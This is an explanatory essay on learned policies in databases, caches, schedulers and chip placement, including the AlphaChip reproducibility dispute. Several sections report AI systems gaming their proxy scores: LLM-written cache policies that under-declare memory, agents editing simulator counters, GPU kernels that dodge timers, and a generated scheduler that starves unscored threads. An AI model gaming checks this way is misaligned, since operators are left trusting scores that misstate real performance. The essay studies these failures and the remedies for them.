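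### Indexes that the database removes again

A revert rate does exist for Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's database service. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database*, by Das, Grbic and colleagues, describes how the service can automatically create indexes, which are extra sorted structures that speed up some searches. The service creates an index, compares query performance before and after, and removes the index if it brings no improvement or slows queries down. Tools that choose indexes typically search through candidates using the optimiser's cost estimates, so the choice needn't involve a trained model, but the safeguard would be the same if it did.

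*Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which about 11% of the automatically created indexes had to be removed because they slowed queries. This rate is not an exact measure of bad indexes, since it may include good ones that looked bad because of noise and excludes any bad ones that the service missed.

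In Wu and colleagues' tests, tuning 724 queries separately cut their total running time by 47%, but 46 of them slowed down. In most of the serious slowdowns, the new index led the optimiser to choose a loop join based on an underestimated row count, the same mistake as in the example of Japanese films. Wu and colleagues call it "naive" to remove every recommended index after a slowdown, because an index that slows one query may help many others. They suggest telling the optimiser to avoid the index for the affected query instead.

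The service monitors an index for only a limited time. Brent Ozar's *Performance Tuning* (2019) quotes Microsoft as saying that validation can take up to 72 hours for queries that seldom run, and SQLPerformance's *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) adds that the service doesn't review the index again afterwards. A report that runs once a month has about a 10% chance of running within those three days. SQLPerformance also notes that an administrator who creates a recommended index by hand gets no validation. These accounts are several years old, but Microsoft is still expanding the feature and now turns on automatic index creation by default for SQL databases in Fabric, its newer data platform.

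### Harm before the monitor fires

Every design that reverts a bad change lets some harm happen first. Microsoft's *Improved Automatic Tuning boosts your Azure SQL Database performance* reports that the time needed to notice and undo a bad change fell from about 12 hours to at most one. Many businesses can tolerate an hour of slow queries, but reverting a change can't undo a robot's missed turn or a processor's leak of a password.

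Some delay in detecting a slowdown is unavoidable. If a query's running time has a standard deviation of half its mean, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% slowdown, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 400 runs under each plan. A query that runs once an hour would take 16 days to produce that many. A doubling of the running time can be detected within a handful of runs. Microsoft's current method for correcting bad query plans therefore repeats a statistical test as runs accumulate, rather than deciding once.

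Checking the model as well as its effects can save time. One of SOL's agents moves little-used data to slower memory, and its target is to keep at least 80% of accesses in fast memory. On a workload that Wang and colleagues deliberately made hard to learn, the check on actual accesses took several minutes to repair one failure. The check on the model's accuracy prevented that failure by rejecting the bad predictions. The agent met its target 90% of the time with both checks, compared with 66% with neither.

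### Properties that nobody can observe

A cloud operator can't look inside a customer's virtual machine, so it has to rely on indirect measures. The agent that adjusts processor speed tracks instructions per second because it can't measure how long the customer's requests take. Another agent, which lends out idle cores, can't measure demand when it matters most, which is when a virtual machine is using all its available cores. If all eight available cores are in use, the readings are the same whether the machine needs eight or twelve. The agent discards these readings because training on them would teach the model to underestimate demand.

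The operator also can't tell whether the new rule is better than the old one while only the new rule runs. Running a comparison adds overhead but makes the difference measurable. SOL's memory agent scans a random 10% of memory regions at the highest frequency, which shows how many accesses its less frequent scans miss. For a cache, the operator could leave a few randomly chosen servers on the old rule and compare hit rates.

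### Guardrails that set one another off

Saxena and colleagues warn that several guardrails can form a loop, where preventing one violation causes another. Suppose a learned policy reads files ahead of time. One guardrail switches to a cautious rule when memory is over 90% full, and another switches back to the learned policy when reads take more than 20 ms. On a machine with little free memory, the learned policy fills the memory and the cautious rule makes reads slow, so the kernel alternates between them indefinitely, even though each guardrail works as its developer intended. A minimum time between switches would slow the alternation, but someone would still have to decide whether free memory or fast reads matter more.

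Retraining can form a loop too, and a malicious program can start one by producing unusual inputs until the guardrail triggers retraining. This uses up computing time and may also let the program influence the new training data. Saxena and colleagues say that retraining needs protection against this abuse but don't specify any. Limiting how often retraining may run would limit the computing time it uses but wouldn't make the training data trustworthy.

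### A fallback that no longer works

Falling back requires the old rule to be ready to take over. Saxena and colleagues argue that most operating-system policies need little history and can often start making decisions immediately. That is plausible for a simple scheduler, but an LRU cache initially has no basis for choosing what to evict if the learned policy hasn't recorded when each item was last used.

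The learned policy may also have changed the system so much that the old rule no longer works. SOL's memory agent has a clean-up function that moves data back into fast memory until everything has returned or the fast memory is full. If the operator has given that memory to other customers, the clean-up stops before all the data has returned. Capacity planning can create the same problem more slowly. YouTube's learned cache policy cut missed data at peak hours by 9.1%, so a return to the old rule would raise it by about 10%. If the company had since bought fewer disks and network links because of the saving, the fallback would overload them at the busiest time of day.

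Keeping a few servers on the old rule also helps here, because engineers will notice if an update breaks that rule. Holding back 2% of servers would reduce a 9.1% saving by less than 0.2 percentage points. This doesn't test what happens when every server switches to the old rule at once, so the operator also has to rehearse that switch, preferably at a quiet hour and with enough spare capacity to survive a failure.

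## Policies that language models write as code

A learned policy can also be an ordinary program that a language model writes and a search selects, so no model runs at decision time.

### Propose, score and select

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, describe a search of this kind called PolicySmith. For a cache, an engineer supplies the outline of a function that gives each item a score, and the cache evicts the item with the lowest score. The search fills in the function:

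1. A language model receives a description of the task, a list of the information it may use (such as access counts, sizes and recent evictions) and two simple examples, one of them LRU.
2. It writes 25 candidate functions.
3. A checker sends back any that don't compile, with the error message.
4. A simulator replays a recorded workload with each working candidate and measures its miss rate.
5. The two best functions so far become the examples for the next round.

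The search ends after 20 rounds and 500 candidates. Eight such searches cost about $7 in model fees.

One of the resulting rules is about 20 lines long. It gives an item 20 points for each request so far and subtracts one point for every 500 bytes of its size. An item of 50,000 bytes with ten requests starts with 200 − 100 = 100 points, and one of 5,000 bytes with two requests starts with 40 − 10 = 30. Later lines add or subtract fixed amounts; for instance, unusually large items lose 25 points.

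Dwivedula and colleagues argue that neural policies are opaque, need complicated training pipelines and take time to run, and that code avoids most of these problems. Each of their eight cache rules matched or beat every established rule in the comparison on the workload used to find it. On other workloads from the same collection, one rule beat every established rule 64% of the time and another only 14%.

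The researchers also had the model write congestion control programs for Linux, which can load small programs into a running kernel after a built-in verifier checks them for unsafe operations. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the verifier on the first attempt and another 19 passed after the model saw the error messages. The programs that passed used between 23% and 98% of a test link's capacity, so passing the verifier was a poor indicator of how well a program controlled congestion.

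### A scheduling rule at Google

The best-known production example comes from AlphaEvolve, a search system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, built at Google DeepMind. It improved the rule by which Borg ranks machines for a new job. A machine that runs out of processor cores while it still has plenty of memory can't accept more jobs, which strands the memory. The new rule tries to prevent this. If a job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

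−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg prefers the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. Here are the scores for a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB:

| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.56 |
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

The first machine ranks last because the job would leave it with one core and 48 GB. The table also shows that the published rule ranks the emptier of two equally balanced machines higher. Anyone can work this out from the formula in a few minutes, but it would be much harder to work out from a neural network's weights.

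The search scored candidates in a simulator of Google's data centres, and the team then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search hadn't used. After Google installed the rule across its fleet, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. By May 2025, the rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Google measured the saving itself, but it did so on the live fleet, and the result agrees with the simulator. Borg still excludes machines without enough room before it applies the rule.

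According to *AlphaEvolve*, the team preferred code to deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. Google has since applied the AlphaEvolve system to the rules that arrange a compiled program's instructions in memory (Ananda, Gupta and Grossman, 2026, *AI-PROPELLER*) and offers it to outside customers through Google Cloud.

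### A better score from a false declaration

A search with more freedom can go wrong in ways that don't show up in the score. In *VULCAN* (EuroSys 2027), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 write complete cache policies, including their memory-management code. They scored the policies on ten recorded workloads in libCacheSim, a cache simulator.

The first experiment was a search of 50 iterations. A policy in libCacheSim must declare how many bytes of metadata it keeps about each item, so that the simulator can count those bytes towards the cache's capacity. Several policies, including the best scorer, declared 16 bytes while using up to 40. The simulator therefore let them hold more items than would actually fit, which raised their hit rates.

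Suppose a cache has 1,400,000 bytes and each item takes 100, plus 40 bytes for the policy's notes. The cache can hold 10,000 items. If the policy declares only 16 bytes of notes per item, the simulator admits 12,068 items, or 21% more. With 4,000-byte items, the same false figure would admit only 0.6% more, so the advantage depends on the item sizes in the workload.

After the researchers corrected the declarations by hand, the best policy improved on first-in-first-out, a basic rule that evicts whatever arrived earliest, by 1.2% to 13.66%, depending on the workload. Several hand-written rules perform about as well.

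In the second experiment, a coding agent could inspect the simulator's code, edit it and run tests until it had used up a fixed budget. Of the ten policies produced in independent runs, four altered internal counters they were only supposed to read. The tests missed another fault, a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice and may crash or corrupt other data. The simulator has two ways of removing an item, and the bug was in the one the tests didn't use. The best of the ten policies improved on first-in-first-out by 0.2% to 23%.

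The paper's appendix gives different figures for these experiments. It reports that all fifty policies in the first search under-declared their memory. Before any correction, that search appeared to improve on first-in-first-out by 3% to 5.1%, and the agents by 36.4% to 46.8%. Both versions describe the same kinds of fault, but because their figures differ, readers cannot tell how much of the first search's gain came from the false declarations.

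A *proxy score* is a number that stands in for what the operator wants and that a component is trained or selected to improve. Here the operator wants more hits from a given amount of memory. The proxy score was the hit rate in a simulator that accepted each policy's own figure for its memory use. A policy games the score if it raises the number without giving the operator more of what they want. Machine-learning researchers usually call this reward hacking.

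Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model meant to cheat, and it may simply have miscounted, but the operator gets the same misleading score either way. A search can favour a false declaration even if it was accidental. If two policies make equally good decisions and one under-declares its memory, that one holds more items and scores higher, so the search keeps it and uses it as an example for later candidates.

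The agents' faults are less clearly cases of gaming. At least some of the policies stored the current time in a field that belonged to the simulator, but the paper doesn't show that this improved their scores. The double free was an ordinary bug. The proxy score did not penalise either fault.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a language model to write faster graphics-processor code for 250 standard calculations, with the measured speed as its reward. The benchmark timed only the processor's main queue of work. Some generated programs put their work in additional queues, so the timer stopped before the work had finished. In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 programs did this, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Other programs postponed the calculation until the correctness check read the result, after the timer had stopped.

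Better tests catch much of this but not all. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) flagged 14.5% of an agent's submissions for gaming a newer benchmark at NVIDIA. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 453 winning programs that had already passed a stricter speed comparison and hidden correctness tests. Two language models reviewed the code, and the audit confirmed six more cases of gaming.

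### Leaving less for the model to write

Dwivedula and colleagues first tried a much narrower task for the cache. An existing rule picked eight candidates for eviction, and the generated code only chose among them, much as the neural network does in YouTube's cache. The code had no direct access to the simulator. These are the results beside those of the freer searches, using the figures from the paper's main text:

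| What the model wrote | Faults found | Best policy's improvement on first-in-first-out |
|---|---|---|
| Complete policy, 50 iterations | False memory declarations | 1.2–13.66% after correction |
| Complete policy, ten agent runs | Altered counters, one double free | 0.2–23% |
| Choice among eight items picked by LRU | None | 0.05–7.76% |
| Choice among eight items picked by first-in-first-out | None | 0.01–0.19% |

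The faults disappeared, along with nearly all of the gain. Plain LRU, with no generated code, improved on first-in-first-out by 0.04% to 7.53%, almost exactly as much as the version with generated code. A narrow choice can still be useful. YouTube's network achieves a worthwhile saving with even fewer candidates, though it trains on live requests and YouTube's traffic is very different from these workloads.

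Vulcan, the system the paper proposes, lets the model choose among all the items, but only by writing one of two kinds of function. A *value* function turns observations into a number, such as the size of a congestion window. A *rank* function scores each candidate (for example, each item in a cache) separately, and the host system uses the resulting order. Both are stateless, meaning they store nothing between calls.

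Good policies often need some history, such as an average over the last 20 readings. The model can request it from a library of *listeners*, which collect and summarise data. Human developers write and check the listeners once. They also write the code that determines when to call the policy and carries out its decision. In the paper's examples this took 62 to 104 lines per task, and the same 74 lines were used for 32 different cache searches.

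The model has to write its function in Anvil, a small language that leaves out the features behind many common bugs:

| Missing from Anvil | What the generated code therefore can't do |
|---|---|
| Pointers and arrays | Read or write the wrong part of memory |
| Heap allocation (requesting memory while running) | Release memory twice, or use more and more of it |
| Recursion and unbounded loops | Run forever |

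A compiler rejects any program that breaks these rules and translates the rest into C. Every valid Anvil program has *execution safety*, which means it terminates without crashes, memory errors or leaks, so nobody has to prove each new policy safe. This guarantee holds only if the listeners and other outside functions that the program calls are also safe.

These limits would have prevented the earlier faults. A policy that stores nothing has no memory use to declare, and it can't reach the simulator's counters or release memory.

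### What the limits cost

Dwivedula and colleagues tested Vulcan on three tasks. It did best at scheduling jobs on spot machines, which cloud providers rent cheaply but can take back at any time. Each job must finish by a deadline, so the scheduler has to decide when to use a spot machine, when to wait for one and when to pay full price. The generated rule tracks how often spot machines have recently been available and stops waiting sooner when they are scarce. Over 21,600 simulated jobs, it saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple rule that waits for spot machines as long as the deadline allows. That was nearly 4.9 times the saving from the best published hand-written rule and 1.7 times the saving from a search without Vulcan's limits.

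In a harder version with several regions, Vulcan's savings were only about 7% smaller than those of the unrestricted search. In the simpler version, Vulcan's limits may have helped by giving the search fewer programs to explore.

The cache results are more modest. Vulcan generated a separate rule for each of 32 combinations of workload, cache size and type of item. These rules beat all nine existing methods in two cases and ranked among the top three in 13. The paper's headline figure, a miss rate as low as half that of existing rules, comes from comparisons with individual rules in specific cases. On one Twitter workload, for example, Vulcan's rule missed 35.4% of requests, while SIEVE, a simple and well-regarded rule, missed 73.4%.

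The third task was deciding which data to move from slow memory to fast memory. Vulcan found one rule by searching on an emulator. On real hardware, one test program ran 14.2% faster with this rule than with a recent hand-written system, but the search had used that program to score candidate rules. The rule matched the hand-written system on the other programs. Another rule reached only 96% of the hand-written system's performance on the program used to find it.

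Code without a neural network can still be slow. Compared with first-in-first-out, the cache simulations took an average of 13.4 times as long with Vulcan's rules and 361 times as long with the model-based rule from *Learning Relaxed Belady*. LRU took about as long as first-in-first-out. Vulcan could therefore be a good replacement for a neural policy and still be too slow for a cache that now uses LRU. Anvil guarantees that a program will finish, but the program may still take a long time.

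### Safe programs that make bad decisions

Anvil can't guarantee good decisions either. A function that returns the negative of an item's request count is valid Anvil, and it would make the cache evict its most popular items first. A simulator would quickly reveal this mistake, but not harm that the proxy score doesn't measure.

Linux now lets people load their own scheduler into a running system after the kernel's verifier has checked it. In *POLYMORPH*, Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (November 2026) had a coding agent write a scheduler and improve it by trial and error on four workloads. One workload had 11 threads that were always busy and 44 that computed briefly and then slept. The score for this workload counted only the work of the 11 busy threads, and the agent's scheduler raised it partly by almost stopping the other 44. The scheduler passed the verifier, and it didn't need to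 access forbidden memory, because the harm came entirely from which thread it ran next.

The scheduler also had strengths. On a database that shared the processor with other work, its tail latency was less than half that of the researchers' own scheduler. On the four workloads the agent had used, it improved on Linux's default scheduler 3.95-fold on average, compared with 3.08-fold for the researchers' design. On two new workloads, the two schedulers performed about equally, with improvements of 2.16-fold and 2.19-fold.

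One remedy for starvation is to put the neglected work into the score. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, do this for complete Linux schedulers that a language model writes. They first measure the work *T*₀ that background programs get done under the default scheduler. If they get *T* done under a new scheduler, and a share ρ of the original amount must remain, the shortfall is

max(0, (ρ*T*₀ − *T*) / *T*₀).

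The system accepts a scheduler only if this shortfall is zero and the main program meets its own target. In one test, the main program was Redis, a widely used in-memory database, and the background program performed 40,743 operations a second under the default scheduler. With ρ at 85%, the background program had to perform at least 34,632. A scheduler that cut it to 20,000 would have a shortfall of 0.36, and the system would reject it however fast Redis became. The scheduler that MorphSched wrote for this test kept 89.2% of the background work and reduced Redis's tail latency from 14.1 ms to 10.9 ms.

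Across 120 combinations of machine, main program and background work, the generated schedulers improved the main program's target measure by an average of 26.5% over the default. That measure was tail latency for the three online services and throughput for a processor benchmark. Average latency, which the score left out, got worse in nine of the 90 cases that involved online services, by up to 8.7%. Zhang and colleagues tested each scheduler only on the combination it was generated for, so the results don't show how it would handle a different workload. They say their checks are "not a formal correctness proof" and that production use would need longer stress tests and guardrails.

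### Rules that fit yesterday's workload

Sysman and colleagues tested generated policies for the cache in which Linux keeps recently used parts of files. They ran each search on a four-minute sample of a workload, then tested its best policy on a later 25-minute stretch. The generated policies were competitive with existing rules on the samples. On the later data, the best type of generated policy improved throughput over the Linux version of LRU by an average of 2.9% across the workloads, compared with 4.2% for a hand-written rule called LHD. Some of the generated programs contained many fixed numbers that seemed to suit only the sample.

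This is consistent with Google's result. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a short formula with no such constants, and its search used records from the whole fleet. An operator can repeat Google's check by setting aside some recent workloads before the search begins.

The researchers' own system, Polymorph, uses the language model only once, when an agent writes a general cache policy with adjustable settings, such as how many requests an item needs before it moves to a better-protected list. While the cache runs, a small program changes one setting at a time. It keeps a change only if performance beats a fresh measurement of the old setting by more than 4% twice in a row. On the later data, Polymorph improved throughput by an average of 8.4%, the best in the comparison, and came first or tied for first on five of the 11 workloads.

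Polymorph has only part of the auditing advantage of fixed code, because its settings change with the workload even though the program stays the same. Reconstructing a decision therefore requires a record of the settings in effect at the time. The choice among settings also depends on another proxy score, the number of times per second that programs use data in the cache.

### Reading the code

In the Vulcan experiments, the researchers found the false memory declarations by reading the programs, after the programs had scored well in tests. A person can also check the seven lines of Google's scheduling rule thoroughly, and proving a property of such a short formula is usually far easier than proving one about a neural network. But MorphSched produced a scheduler of several hundred lines for each of 120 combinations, leaving well over ten thousand lines for someone to read. Dwivedula and colleagues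 themselves call manual review impractical at scale, which is why Anvil enforces execution safety automatically.

Readable code can also mislead. The published version of Google's rule calls *c* and *m* "residuals", which suggests they measure what the job would leave, but they measure what it would take. One line of the PolicySmith cache rule subtracts points for the time since an item's last request, and the paper describes it as a penalty on old items. But the cache recalculates a score only when an item arrives or someone requests it, so an item that nobody requests keeps its old score. The line can't do what it appears to do, and a reader would notice this only by also checking when the cache calls the function. Vulcan's cache searches recalculate scores at the same times, and their instructions to the model warn that such a line has no effect.

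## Chip placement and the difficulty of checking a published claim

Anyone can read Google's short scheduling rule and work out how it ranks machines. Outsiders have far less information about AlphaChip, the learned component Google uses to lay out its own chips. Specialists have argued since 2021 about whether AlphaChip beats older methods.

### Placing the large parts

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller. A block can contain a few hundred *macros*, which are mostly memory arrays, and millions of *standard cells*, which are small logic gates. A file called the netlist records which parts each wire must connect. In macro placement, an engineer or a program chooses a position for every macro. Commercial design software then fits the standard cells into the remaining space and routes the wires.

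Wire length, congestion and density give an early idea of how good a placement is. Long wires slow signals down and use more power. Congestion means that too many wires need to cross the same area, so some must take detours or the software can't finish routing. Density is how tightly parts fill an area. Reducing wire length conflicts with reducing the other two, because moving connected macros closer together shortens the wires but crowds the area.

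Nobody knows the exact length of a wire before routing, so programs estimate it from the smallest rectangle around the points it connects:

(max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*).

For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a neural network to place macros. Each round of training works as follows:

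1. The network places the macros one at a time on a grid, largest first. A filter removes positions where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense.
2. A quick method that treats wires as springs places the standard cells in clusters.
3. The program computes the reward, −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density), where λ and γ are fixed weights.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network towards placements that earned more.

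In a first step called *pre-training*, the network trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips (TPUs). It then trained for up to six hours on each new block.

The reward is a proxy score because commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement properly, and training needs tens of thousands of examples. The proxy is a weighted sum that takes milliseconds to compute, but it doesn't include timing, power or area.

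Suppose signals on two paths must arrive within 900 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second). The gates on each path take 500 ps, and each millimetre of wire adds 70 ps. If both wires are 5 mm long, both signals arrive after 850 ps. If one wire is 2 mm and the other 8 mm, the signal on the longer wire arrives after 1,060 ps, which is 160 ps too late. A reward based on total wire length would be the same for both layouts, because the total is 10 mm in each.

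### Whether the chip works

A bad placement doesn't normally lead to a faulty chip, because engineers run several checks before manufacture:

- **Timing analysis** adds up the delays along the paths through the circuit and confirms that signals arrive within the clock cycle.
- **Design-rule checking** compares the shapes in the layout with the manufacturer's rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires.
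- **Layout-versus-schematic checking** confirms that the finished wiring connects what the netlist says it should.
- **Equivalence checking** proves that the final logic computes the same results as the original description. This matters because design software adds, resizes and replaces gates along the way.

These checks work the same way whether a person, a neural network or an older program placed the macros. They therefore catch placement errors to the extent that their models of the circuit and the factory are accurate. If a design fails the timing analysis, engineers have to move macros, change the logic or accept a slower clock.

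AlphaChip's use in working TPUs shows that its placements were good enough to manufacture. The dispute is about whether they were better than the alternatives. Their use in working chips doesn't show this, because a chip that passes every check could still have had a better layout.

### The original claims

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human engineers on all key metrics. They tested the network on five TPU blocks it hadn't trained on. On every block, its largest timing violation was smaller than the engineers', for example 84 ps against 136 ps on the first. But the sum of its timing violations was larger than the engineers' on three of the five blocks, and its wires were shorter on three.

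They also compared AlphaChip with two alternatives. They judged the layouts from RePlAce, a leading academic tool, unusable on three blocks. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and occasionally accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Its layouts had on average 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's.

Mirhoseini and colleagues gave annealing 2,880 processor-hours per block and their own method 1,920, counting a graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. The 1,920 hours exclude pre-training, which took 19,200 by the same count, though one pre-trained network can be used for many blocks. They kept the TPU blocks confidential, so nobody outside Google could repeat the main comparison.

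### An outside reconstruction

Google released much of the code in 2022. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested it on three open processor designs with 133 to 324 macros. Some parts came only as compiled programs, which the researchers had to reverse-engineer. They also wrote their own version of annealing and compared the results with a commercial tool from Cadence and layouts by human experts. Cadence's tool did best overall, followed by annealing and then Google's code.

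Cheng and colleagues also found that the released code used the positions of parts from an earlier commercial design step, which the 2021 paper hadn't mentioned. For one design, they measured how well the reward predicted the final results, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the layouts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.26 for wire length and only 0.05 for total timing violations. At 0.05, the layout with the better reward also has the better timing in about 52% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

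Markov made a broader critique in a 2023 preprint and extended it in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). Markov's main argument is that two separate groups, Cheng's and a team inside Google, had found annealing better than Google's method. The Google team had access to 20 TPU blocks and gave annealing more kinds of moves and a better starting layout. Markov also objected that timing results vary so much between runs that five blocks can't establish an improvement.

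Another objection concerned pre-training. Markov cites later work from Google in which pre-training on varied TPU blocks sped up training but didn't improve the results, while pre-training on earlier versions of the same block improved them slightly. If the five test blocks closely resembled the pre-training blocks, the 2021 results would exaggerate how well AlphaChip handles new designs. Markov had no direct evidence of this, but outsiders couldn't rule it out without the blocks.

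### Nature's review and Google's reply

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the 2021 paper stating that its performance claims were in question. The researcher who wrote the accompanying commentary retracted it. After a second round of peer review, *Nature* removed the note in September 2024 and published an addendum by the AlphaChip team. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) says an editor had told the team that there was "little that actually needs correcting".

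Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng's group hadn't tested AlphaChip as published. The group had skipped pre-training, which they compared to testing a Go program that has never seen a game. On one open design, the network needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the result it reached in six hours with pre-training. The group had also used 26 processes instead of 512 to collect training experience, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and stopped some runs while the network was still improving. Its designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, whereas Google's used processes below 7 nanometres, where congestion appears at lower densities.

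The criticism that pre-training was omitted is fair, but Google is partly responsible. Its 2023 instructions gave results for training from scratch because it couldn't yet share the pre-trained network. Goldie and colleagues answer that anyone could have pre-trained a network by running the code on several designs.

They also defend the reward by pointing out that Cheng's group calculated the correlations only from layouts that already scored well, which tends to make correlations look weaker. The statistical point is sound, but a placer still has to choose among good layouts, so a reward that can't rank them is a problem. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up that Goldie and Mirhoseini co-wrote, found that shortcuts such as clustering the cells did little harm to the reward's accuracy, but this doesn't settle whether the reward predicts timing.

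Google's strongest evidence is internal. In a blind study in 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google also used AlphaChip's layouts for 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive TPU generations. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

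Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on blocks that don't limit a chip's speed, just to promote an in-house tool. Goldie and colleagues reply that TPUs matter far more to Google than a research paper does, and that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. Their answer is plausible, and growing use by a cautious team is evidence that AlphaChip is useful, but that use doesn't show how well annealing would have done on the same blocks.

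Nearly everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean created AlphaChip, and Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce. Markov co-wrote the study by the team inside Google. Goldie and colleagues say he disclosed neither this nor a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Google had refused to publish the study after an internal committee found that its experiments didn't support its conclusions. An engineer who sued Google after it dismissed him has also alleged fraud. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegation and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the engineer had said he had no evidence.

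### The rerun with Google's own network

Cheng and colleagues repeated their study after Google released a pre-trained network in 2024, and a journal accepted the new version in December 2025. This time they started from Google's network, used 256 collection processes and doubled the recommended length of training. They also added designs for a 7-nanometre process. They kept to 8 graphics processors, citing earlier advice from Google's researchers.

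They had some evidence that they had run AlphaChip correctly. On the one 7-nanometre design Google had made public, their run scored 0.761 on the quantity AlphaChip tries to minimise, compared with 0.787 for Google's published run. Annealing scored 0.750 and used 14% less wire than AlphaChip.

Here are the results for BlackParrot, an open processor design with 220 macros, on the 45-nanometre process:

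| Method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Wire | Worst timing violation | Total timing violations | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 230 ps | 3,013 ns | 11 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 230 ps | 1,487 ns | 64 |
| Cadence's tool | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 144 ps | 356 ns | 0.3 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 191 ps | 868 ns | 0.3 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 97 ps | 322 ns | Under 12 |

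The human layout had the best timing despite having the worst proxy cost, while annealing had the best proxy cost and the largest total violations. On the 12-nanometre process, the human layout again had the best timing and the worst proxy cost. An auditor who looked only at proxy cost, which AlphaChip minimises, would have ranked these methods almost backwards.

Annealing produced less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of design and process. AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in most of them, so annealing's advantage depends on the metric. The difference in computing cost is clearer. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues give, the AlphaChip run in the table would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

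Some of the new results favour Google. AlphaChip's layouts no longer got worse when it ran without the positions from the commercial design step, which matches what Goldie and colleagues had found in a test on one TPU block. Pre-training also let AlphaChip handle a design with 532 macros on which training from scratch had failed, but annealing produced a better layout for that design in 10 hours than AlphaChip did in 189. On smaller designs, pre-training saved little time, contrary to Google's findings.

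The rerun also showed that AlphaChip's results are hard to reproduce. Two runs on the same machine, with the same design and random seed, could end differently, one with a good layout and the other with a network that never learned. Annealing gave exactly the same layout each time for a given seed, and other researchers independently reproduced those results.

### Learned placement since then

AlphaChip's results don't settle whether learning can work for placement in general. In *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement*, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a placer with feedback from later design steps, much as engineers revise a layout after seeing its timing. On public benchmarks, it reduced total timing violations by an average of 32.5% compared with the next best method, in a comparison that included non-learned tools. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve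 Expert-level Placement?* (2026) instead proposes learning the reward from expert layouts, because quality also depends on matters such as power delivery.

Most learned placers still rely on rewards that are simpler than the final measures of a chip's quality. *DiversePlace* (November 2026) explains that they commonly train on estimated wire length because the final measures take too long to compute. An open contest in 2026 gave every team the same designs and a public scorer, which removed much of the argument over baselines, but the score was still a combination of wire length, density and congestion. In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, naveenvenkat describes building a fast copy of that scorer and keeping a move only if the score improved. An open benchmark makes scores comparable, but the final timing still needs a separate check.

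### What an outside auditor lacked

| What an auditor needed | What was available |
|---|---|
| The TPU blocks behind the main results | None; Google published one other design |
| The pre-training data | None, so nobody outside could check for overlap with the test blocks |
| The pre-trained network | Released in 2024, three years after the paper |
| Complete code | Most of it from 2022, but some parts only as compiled programs, and no annealing baseline |
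| Results from commercial tools | Google's blind study, without the tools' names or layouts; Cadence results on open designs from 2023 |
| The same computing power | Half of Google's stated graphics processors and collection processes in the 2025 rerun |

Some obstacles to checking the claim came from outside Google. Goldie and colleagues say standard licences forbid public comparisons with commercial tools, although suppliers have let academics share the scripts for such experiments since late 2022. They also say they asked Cheng's group more than ten times for the processed netlists behind its 2023 results and never received them. The group has since published the code and data for the newer study.

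Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results in 2024 for its article *Updates Spark Uproar*, but Google provided none. The article quotes the computer scientist Moshe Vardi: "People cannot say the claims are wrong". Google could allow a fairer test without publishing a TPU design. Outside specialists could set up annealing and a commercial tool on Google's premises, run them on blocks chosen at random, and have engineers rank the finished layouts without knowing which method produced each one.

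## What an attacker gains from a shared learned component

Only Google can give AlphaChip a TPU block to place, but anyone who watches YouTube supplies training data to the neural network in its cache. Cloud databases and schedulers also serve many *tenants*, customers who share machines and have no reason to trust one another. If a component learns from all of them, one tenant's requests can change how the system serves another, or reveal what another did.

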